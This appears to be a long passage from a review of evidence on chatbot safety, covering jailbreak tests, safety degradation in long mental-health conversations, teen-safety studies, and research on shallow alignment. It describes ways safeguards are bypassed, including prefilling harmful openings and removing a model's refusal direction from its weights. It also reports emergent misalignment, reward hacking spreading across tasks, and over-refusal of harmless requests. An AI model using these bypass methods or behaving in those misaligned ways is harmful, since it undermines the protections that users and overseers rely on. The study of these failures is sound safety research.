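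Most of the apparent contradictions disappear once the tests are side by side:

| Test | Topic | What counted as success | The attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI on GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyberattacks | One technique that works across many tasks | Experts with inside information | Success in every round |
| Timm and colleagues on GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyberattacks and four kinds of weapon | One fixed attack that works on over 75% of requests in an area | Software that could not adapt | No success |
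| GAO on four chatbots | A bombing or a grid attack | One feasible plan | Investigators using common techniques | Success on all four |
| Trajectory Labs on Fable 5.1 | Cyberattacks | A complete working attack from this model alone | Hired experts | No success |

How a test defines success may matter most. A universal jailbreak is more valuable to an attacker because it can be reused, but someone planning a single crime doesn't need one. GAO asked whether its investigators ended up with a usable plan. By that standard, four of Trajectory Labs' sessions with Fable 5.1 succeeded because the testers finished with a working attack. Anthropic asked how much its own model had contributed, which is a reasonable question for a developer but matters less to a victim.

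Anthropic rates jailbreaks by how much ability they give an attacker, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. It has found no jailbreak of "critical" severity for Fable 5.1 or its predecessor, Fable 5. Yet the alleged jailbreak that led the US government to restrict Fable 5 was apparently narrow, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). This suggests that a company and a government can disagree widely about which jailbreaks are serious enough to act on.

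Small changes in the test setup also affect how often attacks succeed. Cisco attacked 15 models with single messages and with whole conversations. For eight of them, the success rates of the two formats differed by more than 15 percentage points, and neither format was always more effective. Turning on reasoning cut the success rate of conversational attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast by almost 45 points.

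The effects of topic and safeguard layers are hard to separate, because companies put their strongest layers around a few topics, namely biological weapons and, more recently, cyberattacks. GAO's scenarios were partly outside these areas. A plan for a physical attack may also be harder for a classifier to recognise than a request for a dangerous virus, because much of the plan may consist of facts that look innocent individually.

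Skill makes a large difference as well. In FAR.AI's test, 6.3% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 1.8% and 46%. Expert-guided attacks were therefore about 12 times as likely to work on Grok and about 26 times as likely to work on Gemini. But once somebody publishes a jailbreak, a novice can copy it in minutes. The seven hours that AISI spent is how long the first attacker needs. Whether later attackers need as long depends on how quickly the developer fixes the vulnerability, which it can't do at all with an open-weight model.

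### What a finite price is worth

People read this record in opposite ways. Davies emphasises that every system's safeguards have been bypassed. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, was pessimistic about defences until recently but is now relatively optimistic that careful deployment can contain the worst misuse. His reasons include better monitoring of models' reasoning and internal activity, and the strong protection against weapons misuse in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products.

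Both positions fit the evidence, because a safeguard can be breakable and still useful. AISI argues that strong protection on the most capable models gives defenders time to use a new ability, and prepare for its misuse, before it becomes cheap and widely available. In cybersecurity that period may be short. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. With that gap, even a perfect safeguard on a closed model would delay a patient attacker by only about half a year, unless developers also found a way to protect open models.

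### What evidence would settle it

To measure how much effort each safeguard adds, one team would need to attack a company's successive models on the same topics, with the same access and the same definition of success. It would need to attack each model alone, then with its classifiers, then with account checks, and publish the hours it spent, including those spent on failed attempts. If a new round of training multiplied the hours far more than adding the classifiers did, the case for relying on training would be much stronger. The opposite result would favour relying on several layers of safeguards. Repeating the work with novices would show whether ordinary criminals face obstacles similar to those experts face.

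No finite test can show that the effort needed to get past the safeguards rises without limit. Several years of well-funded attacks that all failed would make the claim much more believable, though someone who thinks every model is breakable could still say that the attackers stopped too soon. A success after thousands of hours would refute the literal claim, but it would largely leave intact the practical claim that few people would ever put in that much effort.

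Much of the evidence is also not public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Researchers who find one for biological or chemical weapons must join a bounty programme and sign an agreement that stops them from publishing without permission, even after the company has fixed the problem. The company then grades the finding by a standard that outsiders can't see. Both writers have a stake in the matter. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper once reported a serious jailbreak to Grok's developer and got only an automated reply. Still, if successful jailbreaks stay secret, chatbots will look harder to break than they are.

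Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks is more open and lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to collect reports from every developer's users, grade them by one standard, and publish how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long they take to fix. If the body also recorded how long each jailbreak took to find, researchers could finally compare the effort needed to break different chatbots from one year to the next.

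## Whether safety holds across topics, languages and long conversations

Most people never try to get past a chatbot's safeguards, so how quickly an expert could do it matters little to them. They need the chatbot to behave well every time, including late in a long conversation, in their own language, and on subjects its developer may have neglected. A model could withhold every dangerous instruction and still fail someone in distress by missing the signs of a crisis or never suggesting anyone who could help.

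According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. If the share hasn't changed, about 1.5 million people have such conversations each week.

### How long conversations go wrong

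In August 2025 a lawsuit over a teenager's death drew attention to very long conversations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reports that Maria and Matt Raine say ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* reports that their suit alleges ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him, six times more often than he did. That count may include referrals to crisis lines, so it doesn't show how harmful the replies were. If it is accurate, though, the exchanges were far longer than an ordinary safety test.

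The same week, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming any. OpenAI said that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were and let through content they should have blocked, so users couldn't count on them to catch the model's mistakes.

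OpenAI didn't explain why the training weakens. Wolf and colleagues' theory offers one possible reason, since it implies that a small concession makes a larger one more likely.

A long conversation can also go wrong when the model follows its rules but fails to connect the things a user has said. A question that is harmless by itself means something different when the user wrote an hour earlier that they wanted to die. Common Sense Media (2025), an American advocacy group for children and families, tested several chatbots and found that they overlooked clear signs of a mental-health crisis, sometimes because unimportant details distracted them. The group called these signs "missed breadcrumbs".

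OpenAI has worked on both faults. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. The following May, it introduced safety summaries in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A specially trained model writes these short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT can use them in a later conversation. If a person describes suicidal thoughts one evening and asks a related question the next, ChatGPT then has some warning. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious risks.

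The two faults don't seem to have improved equally. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations in which users asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide. In May 2026 it reported a 50% improvement on long conversations in which the risk became clear only gradually. If that means the share of safe responses rose by half, the earlier share was at most two-thirds, because the new one can't exceed 100%. The tests differ and both are deliberately hard, but models are apparently much better at continuing to refuse an explicit request than at recognising a crisis that builds slowly.

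### The October 2025 update

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, after working with more than 170 mental-health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of answers that followed its policy rose from 27.3% to 92.6% in conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% in conversations about unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot.

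OpenAI put a star beside both of the earlier scores because it created these tests, and ran the August version through them, only after releasing that version. When it released the model, its standard safety tests did not cover these problems, and it had not seen the score of 0.273.

The low score also doesn't mean that ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 73% of people with such symptoms. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. An exam made up of questions that last year's class got wrong would flatter this year's class, even if the two classes were equally able. By other measures, the update looks less dramatic:

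| Subject | Drop in bad answers on OpenAI's hard tests | Estimated drop in real ChatGPT traffic | Drop found by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 90% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 95% | 80% | 42% |

The first two columns compare the October model with the August one. The clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered worse than the August model, so their column might be expected to show the largest drop, but it shows the smallest. OpenAI had said that the August model, GPT-5, already gave over 25% fewer poor answers than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies. A further 65% drop would make the total drop about 74%, nearly twice what the clinicians found.

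The clinicians judged only difficult conversations, which may explain some of the gap. They also agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of answers, so the last few points of a score like 0.976 depend heavily on whose judgement the automated grader follows.

### Simulated users and the scores they produce

OpenAI now also tests its models with a program that plays the user, adapts to each reply and tries to draw out unsafe answers over an extended conversation. A system card from August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives the share of replies that kept to the policy:

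| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.996 | 0.965 | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 0.981 | 0.961 | 0.901 |

Between June and August, the share of self-harm replies that broke the policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI accepted that the increase was statistically significant, but it had seen no rise in bad responses when it tried the new model with real users, so it released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy. Perhaps the product's other safeguards made up for the model's decline, or the simulated users don't behave like real ones.

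These scores are calculated per reply. With a failure rate of 9.9%, about 88% of 20-reply conversations would contain a failure if failures were scattered at random, but only about 10% would if the failures were concentrated in conversations where every reply failed. Anthropic's tests count a conversation as a success only if the model behaves appropriately throughout, so the two companies' scores aren't directly comparable.

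Even OpenAI's own scores can be safely compared only within the same system card, because OpenAI revises its tests and updates older models. For example, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.924 on self-harm in May's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) but 0.816 in the August card.

### Subjects on which models slip

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 was weak on different subjects in single requests and in longer conversations. On single requests without a system prompt, it did worse than Opus 5 on illegal drugs and, to a smaller extent, on disordered eating and targeted violence. In longer conversations, it did worse than its predecessor on tracking and surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Good results on single questions about a subject are therefore a poor guide to how a long conversation about it will go.

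To build these longer tests, Anthropic's policy experts describe an imaginary user's character, aims and tactics. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, then writes that user's messages. A new set of tests on influence operations, such as networks of fake citizens on social media, has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. The user gradually reveals an intention to deceive, and even partial help counts as a failure. Each subject has its own marking scheme, so Anthropic warns against comparing scores across subjects.

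Experts who read the transcripts found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes "relaxed a line it had already drawn". It was also slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when the user described the task as an academic or historical exercise. It still refused the most harmful steps. In one test it helped write messages for a social-media campaign, but refused to produce the posting schedule and backdated account histories that would have made the accounts appear to belong to independent people.

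The reviewers said these lapses weren't pervasive and that the claude.ai system prompt reduced them. Still, a year after OpenAI's admission, another leading developer reported much the same loss of safety judgement over long conversations.

Anthropic's newer models haven't clearly improved in long conversations about child safety. Without a system prompt, its five most recent models behaved appropriately in 84% to 89% of these conversations, with overlapping margins of error. The newest, Fable 5.1, had the lowest score. With the claude.ai system prompt, the four models available there scored between 96% and 100%, so the prompt made more difference than the choice of model.

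OpenAI's models are also weak on eating disorders. On the company's difficult tests for users under 18, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.987 for self-harm but 0.808 for eating disorders. The previous model scored 0.635 on eating disorders, yet OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the two models, which suggests that the test is small. These requests may be hard to judge because weight-loss advice is useful to many people who ask for it and dangerous to a few. It is often harder to tell the risk from the wording than it is with questions about self-harm.

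### Languages and countries

An average can also hide a high failure rate in one language. Anthropic's overall scores for single requests pool seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. If each language has the same number of prompts, Fable 5.1's failure rate of 5.33% without a system prompt could mean about 5% in every language, or 37% in one and none in the rest. On the same assumption, the rate with the claude.ai prompt could be at most about 3.3% in any one language.

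For child-safety requests the figure is only about 0.7%, even without the prompt, so the model can't have a serious weakness on those requests in any of the seven languages. But most of the world's languages aren't among those seven, and Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) tried to get consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, to produce harmful content in English and French. Of 420 attempts over several turns, 145 (35%) got the chatbot to produce the content in full. The researchers caution that this average combines products that nearly always refuse with others that do much worse. Models learn from a great deal of text in both languages, so this is a fairly mild test of whether safety carries over between languages.

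The crisis help a chatbot offers also depends on where the user lives. ChatGPT directs people in the United States to the 988 crisis line and people in the UK to Samaritans. Elsewhere it refers them to an international directory. In August 2025 OpenAI had only begun to adapt these resources for the US and Europe. A test that uses American accounts therefore gives little idea of the help a teenager in another country would get.

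### Tests with simulated teenagers

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts that it knows or believes belong to people aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's research arm tried more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT, about half of them before the launch and half after. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the results. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. On accounts registered to 13-year-olds, ChatGPT's answers to those 201 prompts changed as follows:

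| What the answer included | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT generally didn't provide sexual role-play, methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and clinicians judged much of its advice sound. It was weakest at directing teenagers to help. It missed more than one in four of the referrals it should have made, a result the institute emphasised. It had missed 23% before the launch, though, and the difference is about six prompts, which could easily be chance.

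Hotline referrals fell by more, but the change varied widely by topic. The share of answers that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. For eating disorders it was zero in both periods. ChatGPT also offered crisis resources in 27 of its 30 answers about ADHD, where none were needed.

These results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's score of 0.987 for self-harm among teenagers. OpenAI tests for content that its policy forbids, whereas the institute checked whether the answer directed the teenager to sources of help. A harmless reply that never mentions a hotline might pass OpenAI's test and fail the institute's.

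OpenAI disputes the findings, saying the tests don't accurately reflect how its protections work in practice (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). It says its own, larger dataset shows that ChatGPT displayed more hotline resources to users under 18 over the same period. The institute concedes that it can't separate the effect of the new protections from changes to the underlying model. This is a serious limitation, because OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default models on 6 August, in the middle of the "before" period.

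The two sides also disagree about parental alerts. Common Sense Media had earlier found that alerts about suicide or self-harm often arrived more than 24 hours late. In the new tests, the institute opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no alerts arrived. OpenAI replied that links need about three hours to take effect and that much of this testing took place before then. Some accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alert, though the institute doesn't say how many. Two alerts did arrive within the hour on an account with a much longer history of such conversations.

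The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, has reported much worse results. Its *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* describes a 2025 test with three simulated 13-year-olds and 60 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. The group ran each prompt 20 times through OpenAI's interface for programmers and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful.

In November 2026 the group said that 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children were harmful, and that 82% were harmful after simple attempts to get around the safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). In one case ChatGPT wrote a farewell letter for a simulated 13-year-old. The article doesn't give the number of prompts or include a reply from OpenAI.

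This is hard to reconcile with the Youth AI Safety Institute's finding a few weeks earlier that ChatGPT generally withheld such help. The difference is probably due partly to the choice of prompts and the definition of "harmful". Another CCDH test shows how much such choices can matter. Tom Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that the group judged 53% of GPT-5's responses to 120 prompts harmful, compared with 43% for GPT-4o.

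Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, later gave 30 of CCDH's prompts to GPT-5 about 100 times each. They had a language model grade the responses using a slightly edited version of CCDH's definition of a harmful response, and only 20% were harmful. The rates for the later models GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were 52% and 43%. CCDH's headline figures are therefore a poor estimate of how often real teenagers get harmful answers, although even 20% would be far too high for prompts like these.

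### 20,000 real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues also examined real use of Ash, a chatbot designed for mental-health support by Slingshot AI, where four of the six authors work. They took 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. A language model checked each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and flagged 800 of them.

Ash has a separate safety classifier that displays crisis resources when it detects a risk, and it had caught 456 of the 800 conversations. Psychologists reviewed the other 344 and found a real risk in 80. In 77 of those, Ash's own replies had provided crisis resources. The remaining three involved self-harm but no suicide risk, and the researchers considered them borderline.

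Whether three failures is a low rate depends on what one divides by:

| Conversations counted | Number | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Those the language model flagged | 800 | 0.38% |
| Those the classifier caught, plus the 80 it missed | 536 | 0.56% |
| Those the classifier missed | 80 | 3.75% |

The first rate is tiny mainly because most conversations involved no such risk. The third is more relevant to a person in crisis, and the fourth shows how the model did when the classifier missed the danger. All 80 of those people would have gone without crisis resources if the model had not had its own training, and some of the other 456 might have if there had been no classifier. This is good evidence for using both, at least in a product designed for these conversations.

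Ash did worse on the researchers' test sets. When they added a harmless-sounding purpose to CCDH's prompts on self-harm and suicide, 10% of Ash's answers were harmful. One reason for the gap is that requests for dangerous information are far more common in the test sets than among real users. The researchers also tested Ash's model without its classifier.

The two kinds of evidence also measure different failures. The audit counted conversations in which a person at risk received no crisis resources, while CCDH's prompts test for harmful content. If Ash gave someone a hotline number and then bad advice, the audit would count that as a success, so it can't show that harmful answers were rare.

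Another of the test sets, made up of 30 questions about suicide, exaggerates the danger from general-purpose models. The researchers report that GPT-5 answered 54% directly and Ash 11%. But GPT-5 always answered the questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, such as how many people die by suicide each year, and never answered those rated very high risk. Ash answered only 5% of the very-low-risk questions. It was safer on the high-risk questions, a third of which GPT-5 answered, but much of Ash's lower overall figure looks like over-refusal.

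The audit may also have missed some failures, because psychologists read only the conversations that the screening language model had flagged. One user referred to self-harm through a private code of shapes and colours, which the classifier missed but Ash's model recognised. The screening model could have missed similar cases. Stamatis and colleagues therefore describe the failure rate they report as a lower bound.

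Psychologists could estimate how many cases the screening missed by reading a random sample of the 19,200 conversations it didn't flag. If they read 3,000 and found no missed crisis, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of the unflagged conversations contained one. That could still mean up to 19 missed cases, compared with the three the audit found. They would also need to record harmful advice as well as missing referrals, and break down the results by the length, subject and language of the conversation. Running the test prompts through the complete product would show how much of the gap between tests and real use comes from the extra safeguards.

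A similar audit of ChatGPT would matter more, because far more people use it and most of them come for something other than mental-health support. Only OpenAI has the conversations, and the Youth AI Safety Institute has asked it to give independent researchers data and access for testing. This would let them check the company's claim that hotline referrals have increased.

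## What safety training changes inside a model, and what later training undoes

Developers can't train a chatbot on every topic, language and kind of conversation, so they rely on good behaviour carrying over to cases they left out. The argument that training can make chatbots safe therefore depends on training giving the model a general tendency to avoid harm in any form. If training teaches only a narrow habit, such as apologising when a request resembles the training examples, high test scores are weak evidence of how the model will behave in new situations.

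"Thin" can mean that a behaviour covers few situations or that it is easy to remove. Much of the evidence suggests that refusal covers many situations but is easy to remove.

### The first few words of an answer

A chatbot writes one token at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training can therefore make a harmful answer very unlikely by changing only the probability of its first token. Suppose a base model has a 50% chance of starting a particular harmful answer and a 20% chance of completing it once started, or 10% overall. If training cuts the chance of starting to one in a million and changes nothing else, the overall chance falls to one in five million. But if someone gets the model past the first token, it still has a 20% chance of completing the answer.

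Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found something close to this in Llama 2 and Gemma, two families of open-weight models. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer, and revealed the answers token by token to a base model and its chat version. At each position *k* they measured how far the two models' predictions differed, using a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

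D(*k*) = Σ P_chat(*w*) × ln(P_chat(*w*) / P_base(*w*)).

The sum covers every possible next token *w*, and both probabilities depend on the request and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the answer. D is zero where the two models assign the same probabilities. D was far higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so a few words into a harmful answer, the chat model behaved much like a model with no safety training.

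The researchers also tested base models with no safeguard except the opening words of a refusal. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have already learned from internet text that an answer that starts as a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training can get most of its effect by teaching the model to start with those words.

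Ordinary training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example answers don't begin with bomb-making instructions and then switch to a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores the answers a model produces, so once nearly all of them open with a refusal, the training rarely covers what should follow a harmful opening.

Qi and colleagues' remedy was to train on that missing case. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 on 256 harmful requests, and in half of the training examples the refusal came only after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. Attacks of several kinds then succeeded less often:

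| Kind of attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Sampling answers at unusual settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Adding text found by automated search | 36.5% | 18.4% |

Helpfulness fell slightly, with the model's win rate against a reference model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%. The safety gains were largest against attacks that closely resembled the new training, and the attack in the last row still worked about half as often as before. The training seems to have taught the model to resist familiar kinds of attack more than it gave the model a general disposition to be safe.

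Safety training doesn't have to be as shallow as it was in Llama 2, which dates from 2023. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared training in stages with a standard method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Across three models, the staged training suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total. It was 2.7 times as strong between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually worn off. Outsiders can't measure this in ChatGPT or Claude, because it requires comparing the trained model with its base model, which the developers don't release.

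### One control for refusing

Other researchers have looked for refusal in a model's activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations over a set of harmful instructions and again over a set of harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions.

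In all 13 open-weight chat models the researchers studied, with up to 72 billion parameters, this one direction largely controlled refusal. When they removed it from the activations, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers could also make the removal permanent by editing the weights. This had little effect on the model's other abilities and required no examples of harmful answers.

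This shows how easily someone with a model's weights can remove its refusals. The refusals may still have reflected a general disposition rather than being narrow, because the same direction controlled them across many subjects. Training had apparently connected all those subjects to one mechanism.

Refusal in Llama 2 7B apparently didn't depend entirely on one direction. With the direction removed, the model complied with 79.9% of a set of harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6% when it had its usual one, which contains safety guidelines. Qwen 7B complied with 75% to 79% of the requests, with or without its usual system prompt.

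Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared the directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to 11 kinds of refusal and similar responses, including declining because a request is harmful, because it lacks information, and because the model can't do what the user wants. Most pairs of directions were about 53 to 66 degrees apart, and a few were nearly at right angles. Yet pushing a model along any of them had almost the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests increased together, and the main difference was the style of refusal.

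Removing the safety direction ended most safety refusals. Models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities, so those refusals must partly depend on something else. The newer work offers defenders little reassurance, because the refusals that protect against misuse are the ones that a single edit removes most thoroughly.

More hopefully, models often detect harm even when they fail to refuse. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions inside a model for detecting harm and for refusing. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal direction while leaving the harm direction intact. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the internal signal of harm grows clearer as a harmful answer goes on, though it shows up well only when researchers insert the marker that opens the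 assistant's turn. If these findings hold for the largest models, developers may need to focus less on teaching models what is harmful and more on making them act on the harm they already detect.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found that training a model on one task can change its behavior far more widely than intended. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

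The retrained GPT-4o also gave different answers on subjects unrelated to code. Its replies to innocent questions sometimes included violent or illegal advice, praise for Nazi ideas or claims that AI should enslave humans. On a small set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model, and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

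In tests by Betley and colleagues, training on secure code didn't produce this broader misbehavior, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for a security class, for example. Since the insecure code was the same, they think the difference lies in the intent the answers imply. Someone who slips flaws into a trusting customer's program is likely to be untrustworthy in other ways, and text on the internet reflects that. This fits the suggestion by Marks and colleagues that post-training selects a character from the many a model has learned to imitate.

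Models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests did so, but they didn't become broadly misaligned. The models trained on insecure code mostly kept refusing explicit harmful requests while giving malicious advice to people who had asked for nothing harmful. Such a model could score well on a safety test made up of harmful requests. Training can evidently damage either a model's refusals or its treatment of ordinary users without damaging the other.

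A base model showed the effect too, so it doesn't depend on how a company does its post-training. It also occurs with training data other than code. Betley and colleagues cite later work in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, a forum post, looked at reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. After training on tasks where cheating did minor harm, a model's rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks had a similar structure, so this spread is less surprising than the spread from code to politics.

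### Fixes that hide the problem

The natural remedy for a bad lesson is a lot of good ones. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and repeated the usual test questions. The models passed. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python code, which made the prompts look more like the bad training data:

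| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, usual questions | GPT-4o, answers as code | GPT-4.1, usual questions | GPT-4.1, answers as code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Adding the good conversations afterwards didn't fully solve the problem either. Even after 10,000 of them, models could pass the usual test but still misbehave when a prompt contained hints of code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was normal recipes for other dishes. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, and never to someone bored on a road trip.

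A third fix, inoculation prompting, adds a note to the bad examples saying that the behaviour is acceptable in that setting, so that the model doesn't learn to treat it as normal. This also worked on the usual questions. But similar notes in later prompts, even ones with the opposite meaning, could bring the misalignment back. This effect was weaker when the training used the model's own answers or included written reasoning.

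Dubiński and colleagues also re-examined the model trained on insecure code for educational purposes, which had seemed unharmed. They found that GPT-4.1 trained this way became misaligned when a prompt mentioned education. This weakens the explanation based on intent, because the innocent purpose may have partly confined the bad behaviour to prompts about education instead of preventing it.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on how stable these changes are. In its early experiments, a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad training answers. When the lengths matched, further training could repeatedly push models into misalignment and back out. The study also found no internal sign that consistently predicted when misalignment would begin.

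A small amount of bad data hidden in a large training set is the worrying case for a developer. Dubiński and colleagues still saw misalignment when only 5% of the data was insecure code. Their experiments were small and artificial, but they show how a model can pass every standard test and still behave badly on prompts that resemble a part of its training data nobody thought to check.

### Whether reasons help

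If a model can carry bad behaviour learned from code into other tasks, it might carry over good behaviour too. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests that understanding this effect could help models learn safety features that generalise well. OpenAI and Anthropic hope for such generalisation when they train models on principles and the reasons for them, but their results don't isolate the effect of the reasons.

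Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, came close to running the experiment that would. They fine-tuned three base models on the same 4,000 safety-related prompts and 16,000 ordinary ones. One version of each model learned from example answers alone, and another also learned from written reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful. A further version learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on two test sets, and the share of harmless but alarming-looking requests that each model refused:

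| Model | Trained on | WildJailbreak attacks | StrongREJECT attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Examples | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | Examples with reasons | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | Preferences | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Examples | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | Examples with reasons | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | Preferences | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
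| Qwen3 8B | Examples | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | Examples with reasons | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | Preferences | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Reasons made the models much better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. They also cut successful attacks in StrongREJECT, which covers direct requests and six kinds of jailbreak, by about four-fifths for Llama and three-quarters for Gemma. But they made little difference on WildJailbreak's 2,000 unfamiliar attacks, and the difference for Qwen was not statistically significant. WildJailbreak more closely matches the situations not covered in training that optimists care about.

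The comparison has some weaknesses. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, so the models trained on it may have picked up knowledge from a stronger model as well as reasons. The count of refused harmless requests relied on stock phrases, so it could have missed refusals worded differently. Gemma's general ability also fell when it was trained on the reasons. It scored 40% to 44% on a test of academic knowledge, compared with 53% to 55% for the version without them. The preference-trained models did best against attacks, but they learned from a different selection of prompts, which may explain part of their advantage.

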